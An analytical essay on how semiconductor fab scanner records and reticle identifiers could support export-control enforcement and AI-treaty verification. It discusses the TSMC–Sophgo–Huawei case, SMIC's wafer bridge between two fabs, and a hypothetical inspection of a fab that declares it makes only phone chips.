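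Duplicate reticles on every layer would make the grouping harder but still possible. If each of 80 layers had two interchangeable reticles and the fab chose between them at random, two batches of the same product would still share about 40 reticles, while unrelated products would share almost none. But if the fab never mixed the two sets, the identifiers alone would suggest two products. The inspector could check for this by comparing the cell size, illumination and dose on each layer, which should be nearly the same for both sets.

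Grouping reticle identifiers can also undercount products. Fabs sometimes put dies from several customers on one reticle to share the cost, so one set of reticles can produce several different chips. The grouping gives only the number of reticle sets, and an inspector needs a sample of each kind of die in the exposure field to know how many products those sets make.

Grouping reticles into sets could make it practical to survey a whole fab. If a fab had 4,000 active reticles and each design needed 80, it could have reticles for about 50 designs, or 25 if it kept two copies of each reticle. A laboratory could then examine one chip of each design.

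The inspector should take the list of active reticles from the exposure logs, because a count of the reticles in storage would include those for old products. *System and method providing control of reticle stocking and sorting* (Lee, Chen and Tsao, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes separate storage for reticles in use, idle reticles and reticles awaiting disposal. The fab would have to agree to keep any reticle the inspector might later want to check.

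Identifiers can also reveal conflicting records. *Parallel Machine Scheduling with a Single Resource per Job* (2018) treats each reticle as a resource that only one job can use at a time. If records showed J07R on two scanners at once, either two plates would have the same code or at least one record would be wrong. Moving a reticle between scanners also takes time, so exposures with the same code on different scanners a few seconds apart would be just as suspicious.

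### Finding the product's name

Grouping can show that batches 1 and 2 contain the same product, but the inspector needs another source to identify it. One possible source is the order that the fab or its customer sent to the mask maker.

A Photronics patent by Croke and colleagues describes orders that can include the mask's name, product type, device name, barcode, pattern data and billing information. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Mask Order Request* (2020) is a simpler form that asks for each mask's level name and minimum feature size, and has a space for the barcode. The feature size would be especially useful because an inspector could read it instead of estimating it from the illumination. It would still be the size before any pattern doubling or quadrupling on the wafer, and the inspector would have to check whether the form gives it at reticle or wafer scale.

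SEMI's standard format for mask orders, P10, also covers the measurements that the mask maker sends back. It is now inactive, though SEMI says it remains valid for use. Croke and colleagues report that many chipmakers avoided standard formats because they were complicated, and often sent incomplete orders. An inspector might therefore have to reconcile several formats and find some useful fields empty.

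Mask orders would disclose far more than an inspector needs. The pattern data contain at least one layer of the chip design, and the billing details could reveal the customer. The mask maker could provide an extract with only the barcode, layer, feature size and device name, but the device name might be a code name. An outside mask maker's records would also be a useful check on the fab's own. If the fab made its own masks, as the largest chipmakers often do, the mask records would be much less independent.

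The factory's database is the second possibility. A fab has to know which reticles belong to which product to send the right ones to the scanner. In the Infineon patent application *Method and device for control of the data flow*, Albrecht, Haase and colleagues (2005) propose a data set for every reticle that follows it from the order to the production line. The data set includes the chip layout, release number, location, condition and production history. A connected production database determines when and where the fab uses each reticle.

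An inspector with access to such a system could look up J07R and W62B to find out whether they were duplicates or different releases. The inspector might also see how many wafers the fab makes of each product, and possibly for whom, information that foundries and their customers would want to keep secret. The database might list the product only by an internal number. The fab also runs the database, so it could enter an accelerator under the name of a phone chip.

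A declared register would disclose less and depend less on the fab's honesty. The fab would list the identifiers in each reticle set, state the layer and revision of each reticle, and assign the set to a broad category such as phone processor or accelerator. It would also provide a sample chip made with that set, which a laboratory would open to confirm the category. No such register seems to exist for chip fabs.

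The register wouldn't need the customer's name or any pattern data, but the laboratory would see part of the design when it opened the chip. The two sides could limit this by agreeing in advance on what the laboratory may examine and report.

The sample must be a chip made with the declared reticles. If the fab chose the chip, it could hand over a phone processor and register it against an accelerator's reticles. The inspector should therefore choose a wafer during production, track it through the remaining exposures, and take the sample from it. Marks on the chip could provide another check. Chiang (1984) patented a way to mark both masks and finished chips with the masks' sequence and revision levels. If a fab used such marks, the laboratory could compare the revisions on the chip with those in the register.

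Checking the reticles would guard against a later swap. Albrecht and colleagues explain that mask makers measure line widths and distances at set places on each reticle and send the results with it. An inspector could have a few of these measurements repeated on a randomly chosen reticle. A reticle for a different product would probably have different shapes at those places, unless the mask maker had measured only standard test marks that appear on every reticle.

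In the four-batch example, the fab would register two sets of identifiers, one with six, including both J07R and W62B, and one with five. Both sets would include 7F2K. Suppose a fifth batch then used 7F2K, A91X, C44P, J07R and an unregistered reticle, K31S. The inspector would know that the last layer had a new reticle. K31S might be a copy of H83V, a corrected version of it, or part of a different product with the same lower layers. Rules could require the fab to register new reticles before using them and to provide another sample chip whenever the pattern had changed.

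## Export rules that turn on what a fab makes: Huawei and SMIC

Governments already classify chips by process node and fabs by what they make, without a register of reticles. Under US export rules, a logic chip made at 16 nm or finer faces restrictions that a 28 nm chip does not, and a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips can't buy tools that a less advanced fab next door can. Scanner records are relevant to both rules, but two recent cases suggest they would have helped much more with the rule on fabs. In one, TSMC printed accelerator dies that ended up with Huawei, and in the other, SMIC ran a restricted fab with an overhead track leading to an unrestricted one.

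### Huawei's dies from TSMC

TSMC once openly made Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator on its N7+ process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, because of US restrictions.

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC printed a compute die for later Ascend accelerators on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip-design firm. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to show that it wasn't involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*.

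The connection emerged in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October, before TechInsights published its report. According to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*, TechInsights notified TSMC, which then told the Commerce Department, matched the die to Sophgo's design, and suspended shipments to Sophgo.

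TSMC's account gives the company more of the credit. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC emphasised it had alerted the US authorities promptly after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Ascend processor. Both accounts could be true if that order came late in the affair, but Huawei already had the dies by then.

TSMC doesn't seem to have explained how it made the match. It could have compared images of the opened die with the patterns on its reticles. The case still comes closest to a real example of identifying one die in a laboratory and then using a fab's records to trace the rest.

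The number of dies took longer to become public. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* later quoted the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as saying government officials had told it that TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies. If each die nearly filled a scanner field, a wafer would hold at most about 64 of them, so 2 million would take more than 31,000 wafers. Once TSMC had made the match, it could have counted every wafer exposed with those reticles, though it could have got much the same answer more easily from its order book.

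Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that, a year after the discovery, TechInsights still found TSMC-made dies in multiple samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C, along with an older type of HBM.

In January 2025 the US government added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, a list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In August 2026 TSMC still faced a potential $1 billion penalty.

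### What the records could have added

TSMC's scanner records would have shown the process, which TSMC already knew, and the cell size. If Sophgo had described its product as something small, such as a mining chip, a cell containing a single large die would have been inconsistent with that description. But a large die would not by itself have shown deception, because many honest customers order them.

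Comparing dies across customers might have worked better. TSMC presumably still had records of the original Ascend 910, so a new customer's die with exactly the same dimensions would have justified questions, though this comparison would have missed a redesigned die. CSIS also refers to more than one shell company. If two of them had ordered the same die separately, their reticles would have had different identifiers but probably the same cell sizes and layer sequence. Nobody seems to have tested such a check, and two unrelated customers could occasionally order dies of the same size by chance.

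A recipe contains nothing about who will receive the chips. The diversion happened after the wafers had left the scanner. TSMC had the patterns, the customer's name and the shipping address, which is much better evidence than an inspector would have from exposure logs, and it still didn't know that the dies were for Huawei.

More technical detail wouldn't necessarily have helped. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, notes in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file. Even with the file, it adds, a chip's performance can be hard to judge.

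### The foundry due-diligence rule

That document is the rule the Bureau wrote to close the gap. Before January 2025, foundries had to decide whether a chip exceeded the performance limits in US law, and they relied heavily on what the customer told them. The Bureau had told them to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits too. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

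The Bureau therefore chose two criteria that a customer couldn't misstate so easily. They are the process node, which it calls "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can check together.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or finer, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip and needs a licence for any destination. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the three ways to overcome that presumption as the rule first stood:

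- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and verifies the transistor count.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the count.

The Bureau approves designers individually. Authorised designer is a temporary status for companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent company in China or another embargoed country. These companies must also give the foundry information about their customers, which the foundry passes on to the Bureau.

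For the second route, the basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package, and it also matters whether the package contains HBM, according to the law firm WSGR. Most of these criteria concern things that happen a long way from a scanner:

| Criterion | What scanner records contribute |
|---|---|
| Logic made at 16/14 nm or finer | strong evidence, if they cover the whole wafer |
| Transistors in one die | a rough estimate from the process and die size |
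| Transistors in the whole package | nothing, unless other records show which dies go into it |
| HBM in the package | nothing |
| Who packages the chip, and where | nothing |
| The designer's status, location and parent company | nothing |

Die area gives only a rough estimate of how many transistors a single die has. Nvidia makes the H100 and the GB202 gaming chip on the same process, but the GB202 has about 25 percent more transistors per square millimetre. Thirty billion transistors would take up about 305 mm² at the H100's density and 244 mm² at the GB202's. An inspector could be fairly confident that a 150 mm² die on that process was under the limit and that a 400 mm² die was over it, but a 270 mm² die could be either.

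The limit also applies to the package, so two 150 mm² dies could exceed it when joined together, even though each is well below it. The Bureau is itself concerned about this, and an exposure log can't show whether dies will be packaged together.

The foundry knows which process it ran, so it doesn't need scanner records to apply the first criterion. The records would be more useful to a government auditor, who could check that wafers the foundry reported as 28 nm had the short, simple exposure histories of 28 nm wafers. In the Sophgo case, though, nobody has suggested that TSMC lied about the node.

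### How the rule stands in late 2026

For more than a year it wasn't entirely clear whether the due-diligence rule applied in full. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries could take the announcement to mean that they no longer had to follow the due-diligence rule either. The committee believed that TSMC and other foundries had been following the rule, but it urged the Bureau to confirm that the rule was still in force.

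The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder to overcome. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with a parent company there, can no longer use either of the routes that depend on counting transistors. The change extends to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The affected designers can overcome the presumption only as approved or authorised designers. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from setting up front companies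 in Southeast Asia and splitting a chip into dies that each fall below the limit.

Authorised status is also becoming harder to keep. After 31 December 2026, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended this deadline from April.

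For Chinese designers, then, the node is the only remaining criterion that a scanner record could help to check, and the rest depends on who the designer is. This focus on identity is a reasonable response to Sophgo, since TSMC had got the customer's identity wrong. But it also means better evidence about wafers would do little to stop another front company that had an office in an allied country and hid its owners well.

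The rule now covers both accelerators and phone processors because the process node doesn't distinguish them. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below until the customers have US licences, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Samsung has also paused some shipments. Phone-chip designers could previously avoid the licence requirement by showing that their chips weren't for AI. An industry source expected the US to grant licences for phone chips, but thought the delay could disrupt production considerably.

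Scanner records might be of some use once a licence exists. If the licence covered one phone processor, the foundry's logs could show how many wafers it had printed with that design's reticles, and whether it had printed anything else for the same customer.

### What counts as an advanced fab

The rules on chipmaking equipment depend much more directly on what a fab prints. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* describes several overlapping restrictions. The US controls some machines, such as EUV scanners, based on the type of machine, and controls sales of any equipment to buyers on the Entity List. It also requires a licence for other equipment if the buyer is likely to use it for advanced chips, which requires a definition of "advanced".

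The US definition covers logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. McGuire (2025) summarises it in *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by a former White House official, but gives the flash threshold as 144 layers.

Scanner records are best suited to the logic test. The regulation also counts any logic chip with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, as advanced, whatever the manufacturer calls the process. This helps an inspector tell 20 nm from 14 nm processes, because fins should be easier to detect than any difference in the wiring.

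Whether a DRAM die is above or below an 18 nm half-pitch limit can depend on which features the rule measures. SK hynix's very advanced 1b die has half-pitches of about 12 nm for its active areas, 17 nm for its word lines and 19 nm for its bit lines, so it is above the limit only if the rule measures the bit lines.

The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT benefited from a change of this kind. Patel and colleagues report that the original 2022 controls covered its 18 nm DRAM, but that the 2023 rules calculated half-pitch differently, which put the same process just outside them. CXMT also renamed the node, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Its recipes would presumably have looked the same before and after, so an inspector could have reported the pitches accurately both times and reached opposite conclusions about whether the controls applied.

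The regulation has since replaced half-pitch for DRAM with memory cell area, memory density in bits per square millimetre, and the number of through-silicon vias (TSVs) in the die. An inspector could estimate the cell area from the word-line and bit-line pitches. Density is harder to estimate, because a recipe can give the size of the die but not its capacity.

Density alone would also be a poor test for HBM. From the die sizes given earlier, an ordinary 1b die holds about 0.42 gigabits per square millimetre, while an HBM4 die on the same process holds a little over 0.2. The TSV test addresses this problem. A scanner record could show that a die has TSVs but not how many, because that information is in the reticle's pattern.

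A flash maker could go from 120 layers to 130 and cross the legal threshold without changing a single exposure setting.

### Two buildings and a bridge

SMIC's fabs show why the definition needs to apply to wafers as well as buildings. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that an automated overhead track, which they call a wafer bridge, could carry wafers between two SMIC fabs. One fab was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other was allowed to import many advanced tools because it officially ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues argue that the two were effectively one fab.

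SMIC could use the bridge to share tools between the buildings, but the bridge isn't evidence of which wafers crossed, if any. The article's claim that advanced wafers crossed rests on suspicion. The US added more Chinese companies to the Entity List that December, so the second building's status may have changed.

A complete exposure history could settle part of the question, because each exposure in a log belongs to one scanner and each scanner is in one building or the other. In an invented example, a 7 nm wafer needs 34 critical exposures, the number van den Brink forecast for the node without EUV, and SMIC does eight of them in the unlisted building.

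| Logs available | Critical exposures | Closest node in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted building only | 8 | 20 nm (8 exposures) |
| Listed building only | 26 | 10 nm (23 exposures) |
| Both buildings | 34 | 7 nm without EUV (34 exposures) |

An inspector who saw only the unlisted building's logs would count about as many critical exposures as expected from a fab making older chips. The scanner settings might not show that the building was helping to make advanced chips either, because SMIC's finest layers begin with coarse exposures. SMIC could run just those in the unlisted building, where they would look like exposures for ordinary wiring.

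The order of the exposures would be harder to explain. A wafer that crossed the bridge would first appear in the unlisted building's logs partway through production, with exposures aligned to marks that no scanner there had printed. Its records there would then end before the wafer was finished.

If the wafer kept its identifier, the inspector could easily join the two sets of logs. If SMIC renamed batches at the bridge, the inspector could look for batches that disappeared from one building shortly before unfamiliar ones appeared in the other. Twenty-five wafers leaving at noon and twenty-five half-finished wafers arriving soon afterwards would suggest a match, and the same pattern every day for a month would be quite convincing.

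The inspector would also need to know where each scanner was. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Even if a log identified the machine correctly, the fab's paperwork could list the wrong building, so someone would have to check serial numbers on the fab floor.

SMIC could send wafers over the bridge without violating the rules, for example if it moved 28 nm wafers because one building was busy. To show a violation, the inspector would have to show that the wafers that crossed were advanced, which takes the full history described in the section on SMIC's process.

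The biggest gap is that exposure logs could miss processing in the unlisted building. US companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching machines, while the immersion scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan. If SMIC used the unlisted building mainly for its American tools, a wafer could cross the bridge, go through several rounds of deposition and etching, and return without being exposed there. The exposure logs would show only a delay, which is normal in a fab. The track's transport records would be much better evidence because they should list every carrier that crossed and when.

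### What a supplier can judge

McGuire reports that equipment companies from allied countries still have staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, and thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing. ASML might therefore be able to notice what its customers are making.

ASML says suppliers cannot assess for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls. Techzine reports that ASML was responding to an investigation by the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur, which found that its customers included two chipmakers that the US links to supplies for the Chinese armed forces. One of them was part of SMIC. Nieuwsuur couldn't establish what products the resulting chips went into. ASML also said that "National security is the responsibility of governments" and that it follows all applicable laws.

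This claim has some merit, though ASML has a commercial interest in making it. An engineer who repairs one scanner may see a few recipes, if the fab allows it, but not the wafer's other processing steps. Whether a company belongs on the Entity List also depends on its owners and customers, which scanners don't record.

The argument is weaker if it means that nobody could tell what a fab makes, because four months of logs from every scanner in both SMIC buildings would probably be enough to distinguish a 28 nm line from a 7 nm one. But ASML may not have access to those logs, and it isn't clear that a Chinese customer would let ASML share them with a government.

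Inspections in China need permission from the state authorities, according to IAPS, so the US can't collect the logs on its own. The Netherlands and Japan have more leverage over the scanners. According to McGuire, US allies largely don't restrict servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, so they could in principle offer to let it continue in exchange for exposure logs. SMIC would then have to either disclose its production or run its scanners without the manufacturer's help, though the Chinese government might well make that decision.

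## Inspecting a fab that says it makes only phone chips

A treaty could give inspectors a right to a fab's records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks every new AI chip until it reaches a declared data centre.

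Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic chips and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. It would cover fabs that make AI chips and those "potentially producing" them, which presumably includes a 5 nm fab that makes only phone processors. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a later annex.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the same processes make both phone chips and AI chips, but consider the two easy to tell apart because current AI chips have a large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. This is reasonable for a finished accelerator in a laboratory, but neither feature appears in scanner records. The HBM joins the processor only in packaging, and the matrix circuits are part of the reticle's pattern, which the records don't include.

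The draft's discussion of precedents is more cautious. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet monitors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving each other's missile plants. A wafer of accelerators weighs the same as a wafer of phone chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to inspect because their outward characteristics reveal little about what they do.

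If countries couldn't monitor production or stop smuggling, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips altogether. According to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, inspectors would still have to check that working fabs made only non-AI chips. They would therefore need to verify any fab's claim that it makes only phone chips.

### What other proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six of them would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

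*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The inspectors would check the fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year.

More recent work is no more specific about the evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to confirm that a fab stays under a production limit or makes only authorised designs. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that foundries help, since they see much of each chip's design, and notes that inspectors could also infer performance by taking finished chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it feasible in the near term to keep a registry that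 tracks AI chips from fabrication to destruction, but such a registry helps only after someone has recognised a chip as an AI chip.

Two proposals come closer to monitoring the scanner itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes EUV photomasks among the items to track by barcode or radio tag, which would show where each reticle was but not what was on it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests installing instruments on chipmaking machines to count output and catch a fab that under-reports it. If such an instrument also recorded how far the wafer moved between exposures, it would reveal the cell size without relying on the fab's software, but nobody seems to have proposed this.

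None of these proposals appears to include a request for recipes or exposure logs, so an inspector would have to work out from scratch what to ask for and what it would prove.

### A hypothetical inspection

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a 5 nm-class fab processes 20,000 wafers a month and declares that it makes only two phone processors. The first has a die of 10 by 10 mm and the second a die of 8 by 10 mm, with 0.1 mm streets between dies. The inspector receives six months of records from every scanner, including the field layout, exposure counts, illumination settings and coded reticle identifiers, but no chip designs. Grouping the identifiers gives four sets of reticles.

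| Reticle set | Share of wafers | Cell size | EUV reticles | Highest two-pole sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20.2 × 30.3 mm | 14 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 33% | 24.3 × 30.3 mm | 13 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6% | 20.2 × 30.3 mm | 14 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1% | 25.6 × 32.0 mm | 14 | 0.73 |

The last two columns confirm that the fab runs a 5 nm-class process, which it had already declared. They don't help identify the products.

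The cell sizes are more useful. The cell in set 1 fits six of the larger phone processors, and the cell in set 2 fits nine of the smaller ones. The cell in set 4 doesn't fit a whole number of either. The inspector asks for the settings of the machine that tests the dies, which show that it moves 25.6 by 32.0 mm from one die to the next, so each field holds a single die of about 813 mm².

That contradicts the declaration, since neither declared processor is close to that size. The die might be an accelerator, a gaming chip or a network switch, but the inspector can conclude that the fab makes something other than the two phone processors even without knowing which product it is.

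The fab could still say that set 4 is a test chip for developing its next process, and 200 wafers a month isn't an absurd number for that. The inspector would then want to know whether any of those wafers had left the building. A sensible agreement would require fabs to declare test reticles too, so that they couldn't use this excuse afterwards.

Set 3 is harder to identify. Its cell is identical to set 1's, but its reticles are different, and the fab says they belong to a revised version of the first phone processor. The records are consistent with that, but also with six small compute dies for an accelerator or one die of about 607 mm².

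### Why the declaration helps

By declaring its products, the fab limits what inspectors can find without contradicting it, and it has to keep its story consistent. Baker makes this point about nuclear weapons. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, a rival would need to know about many bases to show that the total was false, but if Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can be enough to show that the report is false.

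A fab's declaration can be detailed in the same way, with die sizes, reticle sets and monthly volumes. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 600 dies of the larger phone processor, so the 12,000 wafers a month in set 1 should yield up to about 7 million processors. The inspector can compare that with the number of phones sold with that chip, without visiting the fab. If the fab were using a tenth of those wafers for something else, about 700,000 processors would be missing every month. The fab might blame the shortfall on defects, so this check would catch only large diversions.

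Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a fab that expects inspectors to check cell sizes has an obvious reason to build accelerators from small dies, and might choose dies that fit the same cell as its phone processors. Sets 1 and 2 look right partly because the fab decided what to declare.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses the general problem that verifying something is *not* happening often requires an inspector to search everywhere it could be happening. A fab's claim that it makes no accelerators raises this problem. The fab can instead claim that every wafer it processed used one of the reticle sets on its list, which is easier to check. An inspector can test that claim against complete logs, then find out what each set prints.

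### The same layout without a declaration

Now suppose the fab has declared nothing, and a whistleblower gives the inspector the records for set 4. The inspector knows that each field holds one very large die and wants to find out whether the die is an accelerator.

The answer depends on how common accelerators are at comparable fabs. For illustration, suppose that 5 percent of the designs made at those fabs are accelerators, and that 60 percent of accelerators and 5 percent of other products have one large die per field. Nobody seems to have published real values for these percentages.

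Out of 1,000 designs, 50 would be accelerators, and 30 of those would have the large-die layout. Of the other 950, 47.5 would have it on average. The layout therefore turns up 77.5 times, and 30 of those are accelerators:

chance of an accelerator = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.030 / 0.0775 = 39%

The layout is 12 times as common among accelerators as among other products, but other products outnumber accelerators 19 to 1, so the chance that a product with this layout is an accelerator is below half.

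The result is very sensitive to two of the inputs. The table keeps the 60 percent fixed and varies the others.

| Accelerators among all designs | 1% of other products have a large die | 5% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 76% | 39% | 24% |
| 20% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 98% | 92% | 86% |

The share of accelerators with a large die matters less. If every accelerator had one, the 39 percent would rise only to 51 percent. An inspector who wants a better estimate should therefore focus on how many gaming chips, switches and server processors are that large, and on what share of the fab's work is accelerators.

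Accelerators' share of production depends on which fabs count as comparable. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, so accelerators should be more common among 5 nm designs than among advanced logic as a whole. If the share is 20 percent, the same layout implies a 75 percent chance that the chip is an accelerator. The share also depends on whether the inspector counts designs or wafers, because one popular accelerator could use more wafers than dozens of minor products.

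A small-die layout doesn't rule out an accelerator either. With the original figures, 40 percent of accelerators and 95 percent of other products lack a large die, so a small-die layout lowers the chance that a product is an accelerator from 5 percent to about 2 percent. In a fab with 50 small-die designs, the inspector should still expect about one to be for an accelerator.

More clues would help, but probably by less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose a long run of thick upper wiring is three times as common among accelerators as among other products. If that clue were independent of die size, it would raise the odds of an accelerator from 12:19 to 36:19, a probability of about 65 percent. But large gaming chips need heavy wiring too, so the clue adds little once the inspector knows the die is large.

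If a fab declares that it makes only phone chips, the inspector compares the layout with those of phone processors, essentially none of which fill an exposure field. The 5 percent figure used for other products therefore drops to about zero, and the inspector can identify a contradiction without guessing how common accelerators are.

### Finding out what set 3 is

The quickest way to settle the argument over set 3 is to open a die from a wafer that the inspector picked during production. A laboratory then looks for a connection to HBM and for large areas of matrix-multiply circuits. Phone processors have some matrix circuits too, so the laboratory has to judge how much of the die they occupy. It should also look for the contacts used to stack dies, since the HBM connections can be on the die beneath the compute die, as in AMD's MI300X.

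Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about inspecting advanced chips this way. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, and testing dozens of chips doesn't prove that the next one is identical. They worry partly that somebody could hide a tiny malicious circuit in a single chip. Checking whether a fab makes only phone chips is much easier, because the inspector wants to know what a whole production run is for, and the fab can spare a few dies.

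Reticle identifiers greatly reduce the number of dies an inspector has to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material, according to Baker. To have the same chance of finding an accelerator wafer by random sampling, an inspector would need 22 wafers if 10 percent of the fab's wafers carried accelerators, and 230 if 1 percent did. If the identifiers are trustworthy and every field in a reticle set carries only one kind of die, four dies are enough here, one from each set.

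Random sampling would be impractical for finding a very small violation. The draft treaty requires monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and one wafer with 60 good H100 dies has nearly four times that many. An inspector would have to open dies from 18,000 of a month's 20,000 wafers to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single such wafer. Complete logs could reveal that wafer if it used an unlisted reticle set. The dies would also be of little use until they were packaged with HBM, and the treaty would require monitoring of that step too.

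The IAEA combines rough and precise measurements in a similar way. Its inspectors make quick measurements of many containers to detect whether a large amount of nuclear material has been removed from a few, then use more sensitive methods on a random sample to detect small removals from many. In a fab, checking the logs would be the quick measurement and laboratory analysis would be the sensitive one.

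With a declared register of reticles, the inspector would have found the problem on the first day the fab used set 3 and could have asked for a sample before thousands of wafers left.

Packaging records could settle whether set 3 is a revised phone processor, as the fab claims. If the packaging company put set 3's dies beside HBM, the claim is false. If it put them in ordinary phone packages, the claim is probably true, though the inspector would need to follow enough dies to rule out a split shipment. These records may belong to another company in another country, and a fab with something to hide would presumably choose a packaging company outside the agreement.

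All of this assumes the inspector has records for every wafer. Baker proposes continuous monitoring of a fab's exits to catch undeclared shipments. Monitors couldn't tell a phone wafer from an accelerator wafer by looking at the box, but they could read the wafers' identifiers and check that each wafer had a full exposure history. A wafer that left without one would be a serious problem for the fab.

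Chips take months to make, which also helps the inspector. IAEA inspections can come with as little as 24 hours' notice. With the same notice, a fab's staff could hide some unfinished wafers, but they couldn't replace them with half-finished phone chips unless they had started those months earlier.

### What a recipe gives away

The fab's managers would probably object long before inspectors opened a die. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" against mutual verification of leading-edge production, because foundries and chip designers keep their lead partly through trade secrets. The companies' home governments would also see a leak of those secrets as an economic and perhaps a military risk.

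The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some entries than to others. Nobody seems to have ranked them publicly. The ranking below is inferred from what each entry does and what a rival could learn anyway by taking apart a finished chip.

| Entry | What a rival could learn | Needed to test the phone-chip declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Full illumination maps | how the fab prints its hardest layers | no, unless the node is in dispute |
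| Dose and focus, with corrections for each field | how the resist performs and how the fab keeps lines even | no |
| Alignment settings and corrections | how the fab lines up its layers | no |
| Order of layers, and the scanner used for each | much of the process sequence | only a count of EUV reticles |
| Exact times | capacity, delays and rework | no, dates are enough |
| Reticle codes | number of designs and revisions, perhaps customers | yes, but in scrambled form |
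| Cell size | approximate size of the die | yes |

The illumination maps and field-by-field corrections are probably the most sensitive. They take long trial and error to develop, and a rival can't recover them from a finished chip. A rival with the same scanners could start from them and skip some of that work. Cell size is the least sensitive, since anybody can buy a phone and measure the die. It is sensitive mainly before the phone goes on sale, when it might reveal how large a customer's next chip will be.

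The inspector has little use for the most sensitive entries, because they are good evidence of the process node and nobody disputes the node here. If the fab had claimed to run a 28 nm process, the argument would be much harder to resolve, because the inspector would need more of the process details that the fab most wants to protect.

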